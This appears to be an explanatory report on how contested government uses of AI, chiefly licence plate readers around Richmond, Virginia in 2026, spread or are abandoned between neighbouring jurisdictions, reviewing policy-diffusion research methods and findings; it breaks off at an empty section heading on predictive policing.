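# How contested AI capabilities spread between neighbouring jurisdictions

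## What it means for a contested AI capability to spread

Governments adopt artificial intelligence one jurisdiction at a time. A city council buys cameras that read licence plates, a police force starts matching faces in the street against a list of wanted people, and a welfare office lets software pick which claims to investigate. Residents often object, and neighbouring governments watch. Some adopt the same capability, some refuse, and some adopt it but later change their minds. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's earlier choice influences another's. Most of what they know about it comes from studying laws and programmes unrelated to AI.

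The area around Richmond, the capital of Virginia, is a recent example. Police there use plate readers from Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras feed a nationwide network. In July 2026 Henrico County, which adjoins the city, renewed its Flock contract for another year. On 6 October it announced that it would drop the system and its 122 cameras within seven days because officials doubted that the network protected the data well enough (Moreno, *Henrico to drop Flock cameras over privacy concerns*, 2026). Neighbouring Chesterfield County had 88 of the same cameras under a contract that runs through 2029 (Shaw, *Catching up*, 2026). The two counties thus took opposite positions despite having the same state law and supplier. Four days after Henrico's announcement, Richmond's mayor, Danny Avula, announced that the city would not renew its contract either (Moomaw, *After Henrico drops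 Flock cameras, Avula says Richmond won’t renew contract either*, 2026).

The question is how much one jurisdiction's decision to adopt or drop a disputed use of AI changes the odds that its neighbours will adopt or drop it, and by what route. For example, did Henrico's choice influence Richmond's, and if so, why did it not influence Chesterfield's? If the pattern is regular enough, early adopters' decisions might help to forecast how governments will take up frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

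### Four kinds of contested system

A contested AI capability is a use of AI by government whose legitimacy is in public dispute, on grounds such as privacy, error, bias or lack of legal basis. Most of these grounds came up in Albany, California, when the council voted in September 2026 on a replacement for its Flock cameras. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that a resident objected to searchable records of the movements of thousands of people suspected of nothing. Councilman Robin López said that another agency had wrongly run his plate as stolen, and asked which of his colleagues had ever lived under surveillance because of their skin colour or immigration status. Elsewhere, the Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, is pursuing the legal objection in lawsuits over warrantless use of plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California.

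An AI capability can be contested even when it works. Richmond's police chief says plate readers helped find a double-homicide suspect and an abducted child, and Flock says in Fortune (2026) that it helped close about a million investigations in a year. People can accept both claims and still think the police should not have the tool.

A licence plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and software converts the plate to text. The record can include the plate number, image, place, date and time. The AI involved is modest, and the dispute is mostly about what happens when the records accumulate and many agencies can search them.

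Live facial recognition compares faces in a video feed with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Software reduces each face to a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for people on the list. If the similarity passes a threshold, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person. Whoever sets the threshold has to make a trade-off, because lowering it catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent passers-by.

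Predictive policing software forecasts crime. Some versions rank small areas by expected offences, so that commanders know where to send patrols, and others rank people by their risk of committing a crime or being a victim of one. Both kinds learn from police records, which reflect where officers patrolled and whom they arrested as well as where crime happened, so critics expect the software to send police back to the places they already patrol.

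Welfare risk scoring uses an agency's data on claimants, such as income, household and past errors, to score how likely each claim is to involve fraud or a mistake. Staff then investigate the claims with high scores. In more automated systems, the software itself stops a payment or issues a debt, and the claimant may have little to live on while appealing.

### Who decides, and who counts as a neighbour

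A jurisdiction is a government body with its own power to decide on adoption, such as a city, a police force area, a state or a country. In American policing, more than one body or official in the same place can hold that power. The Institute for Justice keeps a database of local governments that have cancelled plate reader contracts since the start of 2025, and the decisions in it were made by councils, mayors, sheriffs and police chiefs. In Kosciusko County, Indiana, the county council cut off funding and the county prosecutor ordered every agency in the county to stop using the readers.

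In this report, a neighbour is a jurisdiction whose choices could affect another's. A shared border is one way for that to happen, but governments with similar politics also watch each other from a distance, and others share a network. Hutto, Texas, gave up its cameras because partner agencies could search its data without being bound by its police department's rules. Those partners count as neighbours here, wherever they are.

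### When a jurisdiction counts as an adopter

Adoption is a jurisdiction's decision to use a capability, but the term is unclear unless the stage is specified. A legislature can authorise police to use a system that no force has bought. A force can also sign a contract and never use the system. Stephens County, Texas, for example, cancelled its Flock cameras before installing them. In a trial, a force uses a system for a limited time or in a limited place before the decision on whether to keep it. If routine use follows, its intensity can vary in the number of cameras, the number of searches and how long data is kept.

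The Richmond area had all of this going on at once in October 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Flock cameras | Position in early to mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goochland County | 11 | Stopped using them in September |
| Henrico County | 122 | Announced on 6 October that it would end the contract within seven days |
| Richmond | 99 | Still using them; announced on 10 October that it would not renew |
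| Chesterfield County | 88 | Contract through 2029 |

The number of adopters on 10 October depends on the measure. Police in all four places had authority under state law, but only three places had cameras in use or at least under a running contract, and at most one still expected to have Flock cameras in 2028. Judging by hardware gives yet another end date for Henrico, where public works staff did not take the cameras down until the start of November, according to WTVR's *Henrico removes more than 120 Flock cameras after company misses deadline* (2026). Sources also disagree about when Richmond's contract ends. *Richmond is Dropping Flock, But the Technology Could Remain* (Harris, 2026) gives 30 June 2027, while Moreno gives November.

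National tallies have the same problem. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, counted more than 90 cities that had moved to cancel or reject Flock contracts by late August 2026. The Institute for Justice had listed 284 local governments by 22 October. Some of the difference comes from the two months between the counts, but the groups also used different criteria. DeFlock included rejections, while the Institute included counties as well as cities and left out places that only paused or changed supplier.

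That last rule makes Richmond hard to classify. The Institute lists it as a cancellation, but the cameras there are due to run into 2027, and Avula has suggested replacing them with a closed, Virginia-only network. If the city buys one, it will have changed supplier, and under the Institute's rule it should come off the list. Newburgh, New York, appears twice, apparently for the same vote, which Guerra (2026) reported in late September in *Newburgh City Council votes to end Flock contract*. The neighbouring town of Newburgh, which has a separate government, kept its cameras. These are small flaws. The larger limit is that the list includes only places that quit, so it cannot give the share of users who left.

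A yes-or-no count of adopters also misses changes in how extensively a place uses the capability. Before deciding on its contract, Richmond cut its retention of plate data from 21 days to seven, and its police chief suspended access for about 150 staff until they signed new rules. Albany's rejected replacement would have cut the city's cameras from 34 to 24.

### Influence, or the same cause twice

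Richmond's announcement came four days after Henrico's, but that order alone proves very little about whether Henrico influenced Richmond. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, defines diffusion as a process in which governments' decisions depend on one another. Convergence is an outcome in which many governments end up with similar policies, and it can happen without any government paying attention to another. In 1889, the statistician Francis Galton objected that a comparison of marriage customs across peoples might be treating copies from a common source as separate cases. Researchers on diffusion also have to avoid the opposite error of seeing copying where two governments reacted separately to the same thing.

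Neighbouring jurisdictions may make the same decision about plate readers without influencing each other. Two suburbs with the same run of car thefts may each buy cameras without consulting the other. If one company sells to both, a cluster on the map may only reflect where its sales staff went that year. News can also reach everybody at once. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) linked cities' doubts about the cameras to the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, and in August 2026 a Washington Post investigation found at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers, some of them to track former partners. Sterling, Illinois, and Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, both gave misuse around the country as their reason for pulling out, and might well have done so even if neither had heard of the other.

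Richmond is better evidence of influence, because Mayor Avula said two things had changed for him: the growth of community concern, and the decisions of "our regional partners that affect how useful the technology can be to us". But he had already said on 19 September, more than two weeks before Henrico acted, that public feeling required the city to reevaluate its relationship with Flock. Goochland had quit by then, so he could have been responding to its example or to the national news. He also had some reason to point to the neighbours, because his own police chief regretted the decision. Henrico's exit probably brought Richmond's forward, but one case cannot show whether Richmond would have renewed without it, which is why researchers compare many jurisdictions over many years.

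### Four routes

Where one government does influence another's policy, it can do so in four ways. In learning, a government adopts a policy because it appears to have worked elsewhere. In imitation, which Gilardi calls emulation, it adopts the policy to resemble another government, whatever the results were. In competition, it adopts or refuses the policy because a neighbour's choice has changed what it stands to gain or lose. In coercion, a higher or stronger government requires, funds or forbids the policy.

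Avula's second reason, that the same contract was worth less to Richmond with fewer local partners on the network, counts as competition even though nobody was competing. The Institute for Justice's list includes clear cases of coercion. Hewitt, Texas, cancelled after losing state funding, Plano switched its cameras off after the governor told state agencies to stop paying for them, and Panama City and Live Oak in Florida cancelled after the state barred the cameras from its rights of way. Gilardi would prefer to leave coercion out of the definition of diffusion, since pressure from above is not influence between equals, but he includes it because much of the literature does. Any forecast should include it, because one order from a governor can change policy in a whole cluster of towns within a month, and on a map that looks just like towns copying each other.

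Real cases can be hard to classify. The city council of Oxford, Ohio, voted 6–1 in August 2026 to end its Flock camera contract, and residents of nearby cities then pressed their own leaders to do the same, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026). Those residents may have learned something about the cameras from Oxford, or only that a council could be persuaded to end its contract.

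### The use and the rules

A use of AI and the rules about it are separate, and both can spread at the same time. California's Senate Bills 34 and 54 restrict police from sharing certain plate data with out-of-state and federal bodies, and Albany ran its 34 cameras under those restrictions. Rules can help a use spread. Albany's police chief defended the new contract partly by citing the strictness of California's requirements, and Richmond's chief wants to keep plate readers with tighter limits on what officers may search for. Rules can also hinder a use. El Paso, Texas, shut down a 150-camera system and in the same vote barred officials from deploying cameras again without the council's approval.

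Plate readers and laws about plate readers could both spread over the same years, and someone who looked at only one of them would get the direction of events wrong. Abandonment, a jurisdiction's decision to end a use it had adopted, has to be kept separate from rule-making for the same reason. Henrico's decision to end its use, for example, applied only to Henrico.

### Where the research began

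The study of diffusion developed through research on the American states, which reformers liked to describe as laboratories whose successful experiments the others would copy. Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969) gathered adoption dates for 88 programmes and scored each state by how early it tended to act. Walker argued that officials short of time take their cues from states they regard as peers, and that a few leading states in each region set the example for the rest.

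Virginia Gray replied in *Innovation in the States* (1973), drawing on laws on education, welfare and civil rights. A state that was quick to adopt laws on one issue was often slow on another, and the leaders changed over time, so Gray doubted that any state generally went first. Her objection still matters for AI, because a city that adopted plate readers early may be no earlier than others to adopt a chatbot that drafts police reports.

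Earlier work had mostly tested separately whether a state adopts a policy because of its own conditions or because its neighbours have adopted it. Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry's *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990) combined the two explanations in a single model, which estimated the chance that a state without a lottery would start one in a given year from its finances, its politics and the number of neighbouring states that already had one. Both kinds of cause mattered. The approach caught on in a field that had produced hundreds of articles in leading journals by the time of *The Diffusion of Policy Diffusion Research in Political Science* (2012), a review that still called for more systematic work on when and how diffusion happens. The approach also applies to contested AI, but adoption is harder to date. A lottery begins with a dated law, while a plate reader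 programme may begin with a contract, a trial or the first camera installed, and the starting point a researcher chooses can change which jurisdiction appears to have followed the other.

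## Measuring whether a neighbour's adoption matters

Comparing many jurisdictions over many years helps only if the comparison accounts for the other reasons a government might act. Diffusion researchers mostly do this with event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates how each factor affects the chance that a jurisdiction without a policy will adopt it in a given period. Other fields used the method to study deaths, bankruptcies and job changes before political scientists applied it to laws.

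### Estimating the yearly chance of adoption

Berry and Berry (1990) studied when American states adopted lotteries, beginning with New Hampshire in 1964. Their table has one row per state for each year in which it could still adopt. New Hampshire has a single row because it adopted in the first year. Florida, which adopted in 1986, when the data end, has a row for every year, as does any state that had no lottery by then. The states with a row in a given year are that year's risk set. Each row gets a 1 if the state adopted that year and a 0 if it did not. About 3% of the 901 rows hold a 1.

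The quantity of interest is the hazard rate, the probability that a state in the risk set adopts that year. Nobody can observe it directly, since a state either adopts or doesn't, so researchers estimate it from the pattern of 0s and 1s. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and a straight-line formula would sooner or later break those limits. The common solution, a logit model, works with the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The logarithm of the odds can be any number, so a simple sum can go on the other side:

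log( h / (1 − h) ) = a + bX + cN

Here h is the hazard rate for one state in one year. X is a characteristic of the state itself, such as income per head, and b is its weight; a real model has several such terms. N is the number of neighbouring states that adopted before that year, and c is the amount by which each of them shifts the log odds. The constant a is the log odds when X and N are both zero. A computer searches for the values of a, b and c that make the observed 0s and 1s most likely. If c is zero, neighbours' adoptions add no information beyond the state's own characteristics. If c is 0.4, each additional neighbour that adopted multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

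Berry and Berry used a probit model, which has the same structure and a slightly different curve. They estimated that a state with average income, ordinary finances and a governor's election that year had a 1.3% chance of adopting a lottery if none of its neighbours had one, 4.2% if two did and 11% if four did. In the year after an election, the chance with four such neighbours was only 2.2%. Berry and Berry took this as evidence that neighbours matter more to a state that already has a motive to act. However, their equation has no term for such an interaction. The difference comes from the shape of the curve, on which an additional neighbour with a lottery raises the probability by more if the state is already closer to adopting.

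Later work on the same data checked the method more than it changed the conclusion. Caudill, Ford and Mixon (1995), in *A Discrete Time Hazard Model of Lottery Adoption*, used the logit form and also found that a lottery in a bordering state made adoption more likely. *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors* used the lottery data to show how to deal with several things that diffusion researchers had largely ignored, including time. During a national wave of adoptions, the number of neighbours with the policy rises every year, and every state's readiness to adopt may rise too, whatever its neighbours do. If a model has no term for time, c will include some of that general rise.

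### Following pairs of governments

The count N treats every neighbour alike. A big city with good results and a village that bought one camera would each add 1. To find out which governments others follow, researchers can make each row a pair of governments in a given year, an approach that Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, explain for the Swiss cantons. One member of the pair is the possible receiver of a policy and the other the possible sender. Every pair appears twice, with the roles swapped, so 48 states make 2,256 rows a year. The general form is

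y = α + βX + γV + δW + ε

where y records whether the receiver moved towards the sender's policy that year. X describes the relationship between the two, such as a shared border or language, V describes the receiver and W the sender. The weights β, γ and δ say how much each of these matters, α is the baseline, and ε is whatever the other terms leave out. Since y is a yes or no, researchers usually fit a logit or probit version.

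Gilardi and Füglister illustrate the coding with invented data. In 2002 Zurich switches to a health subsidy policy that Geneva and Bern already had in 2001 and Schwyz did not. The Zurich–Geneva and Zurich–Bern rows for 2002 each get a 1, and the Zurich–Schwyz row gets a 0. The column is called "imitation", but it records only that Zurich became more similar to Geneva and Bern, and Zurich's officials may never have looked at either canton.

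Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* shows with algebra and simulations that the standard method of comparing pairs of jurisdictions makes later adopters appear to copy early ones even when all of them act independently. This happens because an early adopter already has the policy when the others take it up. The remedy is to compare only cases in which one jurisdiction had something to copy from the other.

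The length of the period matters too. Suppose the event is a decision to end a Flock contract and each period is a month. Richmond's announcement in October 2026 would count as imitating Goochland, which stopped using its cameras in September, but not Henrico, which made its own announcement in October. Weekly periods would also leave Henrico out, because it announced on a Tuesday and Richmond announced that Saturday. Henrico, the more obvious influence, would count only if each period were a day.

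### Nearness and party in 602 state laws

Lotteries are one policy. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, applied event history analysis to 602 laws that the 48 mainland states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, in twenty areas including crime, education, abortion and voting. Most of the laws came from a database that political scientists had assembled, and 53 came from economics papers that evaluated state policies. Leaving out the subscripts for state, law and year, the equation is

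log( P / (1 − P) ) = η + ΠX + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + β₃p₃ + β₄p₄ + ε

P is the hazard rate, the probability that a state without the law adopts it that year. η is a baseline for each law in each decade, since some laws spread faster than others. X contains the state's own characteristics, such as population, income and the share of people living in cities, and Π contains their weights. The four p terms measure how close the earlier adopters were to this state geographically (p₁), in population, income and employment (p₂), in the Republican share of the presidential vote (p₃), and in which party controlled the state government (p₄). Each β measures how strongly that kind of closeness predicts adoption, and ε is the residual.

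A count of similar states that have adopted a law would rise simply because the law was popular everywhere, so DellaVigna and Kim compare the actual pattern with chance. Suppose a state has not adopted a law that 16 of the other 47 states have. If those 16 were scattered at random, about five would fall in the closest third, which is the 15 nearest states. The measure p₁ is the probability that random scatter would put fewer adopters in that group than are really there, minus the probability that it would put more. If five of the 16 are nearby, those probabilities are 0.38 and 0.37, so p₁ is 0.01, and the nearby states have adopted at about the general rate. If ten are nearby, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.0002, and p₁ is 0.998. The scale runs from −1, when similar states have adopted far less than chance would predict, to +1, when they have adopted far more. It levels off, so 14 nearby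 adopters would give almost the same score as ten.

For party control, the comparison group is every state with the same arrangement: Democratic control of the governorship and both legislative chambers, Republican control of all three, or divided control. All the measures have the same scale, so their coefficients are comparable.

| Similarity to earlier adopters in | 1970s coefficient | 1990s | 2010s | Yearly chance in the 2010s, starting from 5% | Chance over ten years |
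|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | – | 5% | 40% |
| Population, income and employment | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 6.0% | 46% |
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 7.4% | 54% |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 7.8% | 56% |
| Party control, one-party governments | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 9.1% | 61% |

The last two columns convert the 2010s coefficients into probabilities. In that decade a state's average chance of adopting one of these laws in a given year was about 5%, or odds of 0.053. A one-unit rise in p₁, roughly the step from five nearby adopters to ten in the example, multiplies the odds by the exponential of 0.42, or 1.52. This raises the odds to 0.080 and the probability to 7.4%. A one-unit rise in party similarity instead raises the probability to 9.1%. If unusually many of both a state's nearest states and its fellow one-party governments have adopted, the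 coefficients add and the chance is about 13%.

These small yearly differences add up. At a constant 5% a year, the chance of adopting within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and at 7.4% it is 54%. Real rates change as more states adopt, so the ten-year figures only show the scale of the effect. Even when both its neighbours and party allies have adopted, a state probably won't adopt in any single year.

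### Why party overtook distance

DellaVigna and Kim conclude that nearness was the best predictor of adoption from 1950 to 2000. The lead was clear in the 1970s, but in the 1980s the coefficient for distance fell to 0.16, below the 0.23 for similarity in population, income and employment. Nearby states can still be expected to adopt the same laws because they tend to have similar economies and problems, their officials hear about one another's programmes, and some policies have effects at the border. Berry and Berry gave the example of people who cross into the next state to buy lottery tickets, which puts pressure on their own state to keep the money at home. All three explanations predict the same clustering on a map, so the clustering cannot show which of them is right.

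Distance still mattered after 2000, and its coefficient was higher in the 2010s than in any earlier decade. But the coefficients for the two political measures rose above it, and the one for party control rose most. The result holds for states where one party runs the government, but among states with divided government, earlier adoption by other divided states did not predict adoption.

Voters may have sorted themselves, so that those in states under the same party now want the same policies. To test this, DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy views and data on migration between states, using the 33 states with enough survey respondents. For the years since 2000, the coefficient for distance fell from 0.22 to 0.09 and the one for vote share from 0.41 to 0.29, but the one for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. So voters' opinions seem to explain part of the link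 with vote share but hardly any of the link with party control.

Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, shows the same change within one programme. When it began in the 1960s, a state's politics did not predict whether it joined early. When states could expand it under the Affordable Care Act from 2014, with the federal government paying nearly all the cost, those that voted most heavily Republican held out longest, although a larger share of their people stood to benefit.

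DellaVigna and Kim also looked at what happened when a state moved from divided to one-party government. Over the next four years, its chance of adopting a law that leaned the new governing party's way rose by about two percentage points relative to laws that leaned the other way. Laws with no clear lean were unaffected, and before 1990 such a switch made no difference. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it identifies the effect of a party taking power and does not show that the party copied allies in other states. Lobbyists, party rules or groups that supply ready-made bills could produce the same result, and DellaVigna and Kim leave open which matters most.

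A simulation of a law introduced in California shows how the pattern of spread changed between the 1990s and the 2010s. With the model's coefficients for the 1990s, the law spreads mainly through the western states. With those for the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Democratic Northeast, and Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

Mallinson (2021), in *Who Are Your Neighbors?*, reached a related conclusion from 556 policies adopted between 1960 and 2014: the influence of bordering states declined, while the importance of ideological similarity stayed fairly stable. DellaVigna and Kim instead found that distance remained about as predictive as before and politics became more so. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because sharing a border is narrower than being among the nearest 15 states, and ideology is not the same as party control. Both studies imply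 that a state's geographic neighbours predict its next adoption less well, relative to its political allies, than they did fifty years ago. LaCombe and Bricker (2021), in *The Ties that Bind Us*, also question defining neighbours by shared borders. They found that adoption by states perceived as similar predicts a state's own adoption in both the ordinary and the paired model.

Mallinson also combined 507 statistical models from 185 articles into average estimates in *Growth and gaps* (2021), a meta-analysis. Mallinson's summary, *What Do We Know About How Policies Spread?*, reports that on average, adoption by neighbouring states made a state more likely to adopt a policy, and ideological distance from earlier adopters made it less likely. Neighbours were especially important for policies on moral questions. For regulation, the liberalism of a state's citizens and the party in power mattered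 more, so neighbours' influence may depend on whether a council sees facial recognition as a moral issue or a procurement rule. Mallinson also found signs that researchers leave studies with no neighbour effect unpublished, in which case the true average effect is smaller than the published one.

### The same pattern without any influence

A shared cause, such as a run of car thefts, can also produce a positive coefficient on neighbours' adoptions. Suppose thefts surge in twenty towns in one county, and each then has a 20% chance a year of buying plate readers, while each of twenty towns in a quieter county has a 2% chance. No town knows what the others are doing. After two years, about seven towns in the first county have plate readers, against perhaps one in the second. In the third year, a town with many adopters nearby is ten times as likely to buy plate readers as a town with hardly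 any. A researcher with no data on thefts would mistake this difference for a large effect of neighbours' adoptions.

If the researcher includes thefts in the model, the false effect shrinks or disappears. Berry and Berry gave this as a main reason for putting a state's own characteristics and its neighbours in one equation. But this works only for causes that the researcher thought of and measured, and the data will rarely include a lobbyist's rounds or a company's sales territories. DellaVigna and Kim decline to read their coefficients as causal for this reason, and give the shared lobbyist as an example. Even when a neighbour's adoption does have an influence, the neighbour term does not identify whether it works through learning, imitation or competition. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, reviewed 114 studies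 and found persistent inconsistencies in how researchers measured these mechanisms, with similar indicators used for different ones.

One simple check is whether neighbours' *future* adoptions predict a town's purchase today as well as their past ones do. If so, something common to the area is probably responsible, because a town can't copy a decision that hasn't been made yet. A stronger design needs something that changes one government's choice for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. If a state gave out camera grants by lottery, for example, researchers could compare the neighbours of the winners with the neighbours of the losers.

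Experiments with politicians come closest to this so far. Officials may learn more from nearby governments because they think a nearby policy will suit their own area better, or just because they are more likely to hear of it. Cruz and Pereira, in *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, reanalysed two experiments to find out why. In the first, 1,103 German councillors and mayors were invited to an online seminar on climate policy by either a German or a British local politician, chosen at random. Those invited by a German were about three percentage points more likely to click on a link, a difference that could be chance, and no more likely to look into making a climate commitment afterwards. In the second, an American non-profit emailed local officials across the country about an immigrant integration programme in Salt Lake County, Utah. Among the 6,713 who opened the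 email, those who lived closer to the county were no more likely to click. The same was true within Utah and the states around it.

Nearness hardly mattered overall once everyone had the same information, although among German and British officials within 200 kilometres of the person who invited them, the closer ones clicked on more links. Cruz and Pereira infer that nearness usually works through exposure. If so, a city hears about its neighbour's cameras because the same newspaper covers both, and it might be as interested in a distant city's cameras if it heard of them. They reach this inference by ruling out other explanations, and clicking on a link is a much smaller step than voting for a policy or signing a contract. An email about climate policy also could not test the role of competition.

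### What predicts police technology

Body-worn cameras, which record officers' encounters with the public, give some idea of how widely these methods have been applied in policing. The cameras spread quickly in the United States after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, and about half of police agencies had adopted them by 2016. They are an imperfect stand-in for facial recognition or plate readers because many civil rights groups wanted them as a check on the police.

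An event history analysis of 139 American police departments links adoption to a department's own circumstances. Departments were more likely to introduce the cameras where police-involved deaths of minority residents were a more severe problem and where protest movements against police brutality were stronger. Adoption also varied with the availability of federal grants and whether an appointed manager ran the city.

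Nix, Todak and Tregle (2020), in *Understanding Body-Worn Camera Diffusion in U.S. Policing*, surveyed 2,496 municipal police chiefs in 2018 and got usable answers from 665. Among agencies with 100 or more officers, 64% used the cameras, compared with 47% of smaller ones. In every size group, southern departments were more likely to have them than northeastern ones. A larger Black share of the population was associated with greater use in all but the smallest departments, where it was associated with less, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. The model also included the county's 2016 vote for Donald Trump, but Nix and colleagues do not list it among the factors associated with use.

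The survey did not measure what nearby departments had done, and it recorded who had cameras in 2018 rather than when they got them. Neighbour influence might explain part of the regional gap, but there are other possible explanations. Nix and colleagues suggest police unions, which are stronger in the Northeast, and earlier research found that departments with collective bargaining were less likely to use the cameras. State law could also play a part. South Carolina passed a body camera law in 2015 after an officer there shot Walter Scott as he ran away, and all nine South Carolina chiefs in the survey said their departments used cameras. Leaving those nine out hardly changed the results, so that one law does not account for the gap.

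### From state laws to city purchases

Coefficients estimated from state laws should not be applied to cities without adjustment. Party control of state government was the strongest predictor in the 2010s, but it cannot explain why one of Henrico and Chesterfield dropped Flock in October 2026 and the other did not, because both are in Virginia. Local politics might explain the difference. DellaVigna and Kim say it is unknown whether polarisation has reached city policymaking, and the body-camera survey gives little sign of polarisation over that technology by 2018. Plate readers may be more partisan now that the dispute over them involves immigration enforcement, but no one has yet estimated whether they are.

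The definition of a neighbour also needs to change. A state has 47 mainland peers, and its closest third is 15 states. Nix and colleagues drew their sample from a directory of 12,039 municipal police departments, and the closest third of those would be about 4,000, most of which a given chief has never thought about. For plate readers, the departments in the same county and those that share data with the city are more sensible groups. A model should count the two groups separately, because a data-sharing partner can be hundreds of miles away.

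The 5% baseline is a further problem. DellaVigna and Kim excluded laws that fewer than five states adopted, and they counted only the years from each law's first adoption to its last. That is reasonable for studying how laws spread, but it leaves out the many ideas that few or no states adopted. A newly introduced use of AI might be one of those, and a typical city's yearly chance of adopting it could be far below 5%. Estimates from a policy's first few adopters can also change a good deal as more places adopt it.

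The state data leave out repeals on the grounds that they are rare, but hundreds of cities have dropped plate readers since the start of 2025. A single model of first adoption would keep counting Henrico as an adopter after its cameras came down. Abandonment needs a separate event history model, in which the risk set is the places that still have cameras and the neighbour term counts nearby places that have already given them up. The Institute for Justice's list of cancellations would supply many of the 1s, which mark the years in which cities gave up their cameras. The 0s, which mark the years in which cities kept them, would have to come from a full list of users and their start dates.

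## Learning and imitation: predictive policing and licence plate readers

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) distinguishes learning from imitation, competition and coercion by using a separate measure for each.

### Smoking laws in 675 cities

The study covered the years 1975 to 2000 and all 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. It recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, when it restricted smoking in restaurants, and when it made cigarettes harder for young people to get. Smoking laws suited the study because both states and cities pass them, and because a city that restricts smoking in restaurants may fear losing diners to the next town. In the model, a city's average chance of adopting a given policy in a given year was about 1.5%.

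For learning, Shipan and Volden used the share of the state's population living in places that already had the restriction. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city in the state had it. For competition, they took the population of cities without the law that were next door or within ten miles, and divided it by the city's own population. If a small town is next to a city five times its size and neither has restricted smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2, because the town has far more trade to lose. For coercion, they checked whether the state had its own law and whether that law stopped cities from passing theirs.

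| Mechanism | Change in the measure | Effect on the odds, tested alone | Effect with all four in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 percentage points more of the state covered | +49% | +38% |
| Competition | One standard deviation more uncovered people nearby | −33% | −26% |
| Imitation | Nearest bigger city has the law | About three times as high | +58% |
| Coercion | State has its own law | −26% | −29% |
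| Coercion | State law stops cities from acting | −94% | −94% |

The last column converts their coefficients into odds. The estimated effect of imitation shrinks most, because when a bigger neighbour has the law, a larger share of the state is also covered. A researcher who tested only for imitation would have attributed to it much of the effect that is due to learning in the full model.

These measures are proxies. A town that follows San Francisco may have looked closely at what happened there, but the measure would still count its decision as imitation. The 29% drop under a state law looks to me more like redundancy than coercion, since a city has little reason to ban what the state has already banned.

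Shipan and Volden then tested whether these effects fade by replacing the measures with their values from two years earlier. They expected imitation to fade most, because a city that wants to look like its bigger neighbour should act quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence and competitive pressure should continue to matter. The imitation coefficient fell by almost half, from 0.46 to 0.24, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. This matches their prediction, but the fall in the imitation coefficient is only slightly larger than the standard error of either imitation estimate, so the evidence that imitation fades is weaker than the evidence that it occurs.

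The effects also varied with city size. Each extra percentage point of the state's population under a smoking law raised the odds of adoption by 3.2% in a city of 50,000 and by 4.7% in a city of 500,000. Having a bigger neighbour with the law raised the odds by 59% in the smaller city and 34% in the larger, and the neighbour effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Shipan and Volden attribute the differences to big cities' larger and more professional governments, which can make better use of other places' experience. Many of the towns now deciding about plate readers have fewer than 50,000 people, so they fall outside the data, but imitation was strongest in the smallest cities studied.

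### When nobody agrees on what worked

Shipan and Volden's learning measure counts the people living under a law, which they call the "opportunity to learn", but doesn't record the law's results. They defend the measure because smoking laws turned out well. Cities rarely repealed them, and public health researchers found that they cut smoking without hurting restaurants. Shipan and Volden warn that if evidence of success were limited, it would be harder to tell what cities were learning from one another.

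Contested uses of AI rarely meet that condition. Hundreds of local governments have dropped plate readers, and researchers disagree about what the cameras achieve. A measure like Shipan and Volden's would still rise as more towns bought the cameras, and might still predict the next purchase, but it would no longer be reasonable to call the result learning.

Shipan and Volden suggest that policymakers may take wide adoption without repeal as a sign that a policy works. That is sensible if earlier adopters checked whether it did. If they didn't, each new adoption makes the policy look better supported but adds no information about whether it works.

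Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled how people learn from earlier choices in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose police chiefs decide one after another whether to buy a system that does not work. Each has a private hint, perhaps a colleague's opinion, that is right two times in three. Each can see what earlier chiefs chose, but not their hints or their results. The first chief follows their hint. The second makes the same choice if their own hint supports it, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both buy, the third and every later chief will also buy, whatever their own hints, because the first two purchases outweigh any one hint.

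The first two chiefs both buy with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9 and both decline with probability 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they split, and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the whole line ends up buying is therefore 2/9 divided by 7/9, or 29%. A chief who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching hundreds of colleagues hardly helps, even though their combined hints would almost certainly give the right answer. The herd's choice rests on so few hints that one modest piece of public evidence can reverse it.

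Police chiefs can ask each other how a technology worked, but they may be interested in different results. Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, studied cuts to unemployment benefits and found that right-wing governments responded more to how such cuts had affected other governments' election results, while left-wing governments responded more to their policy effects. Two councils can likewise read the same report on plate readers correctly and draw opposite lessons from it.

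### Predictive policing

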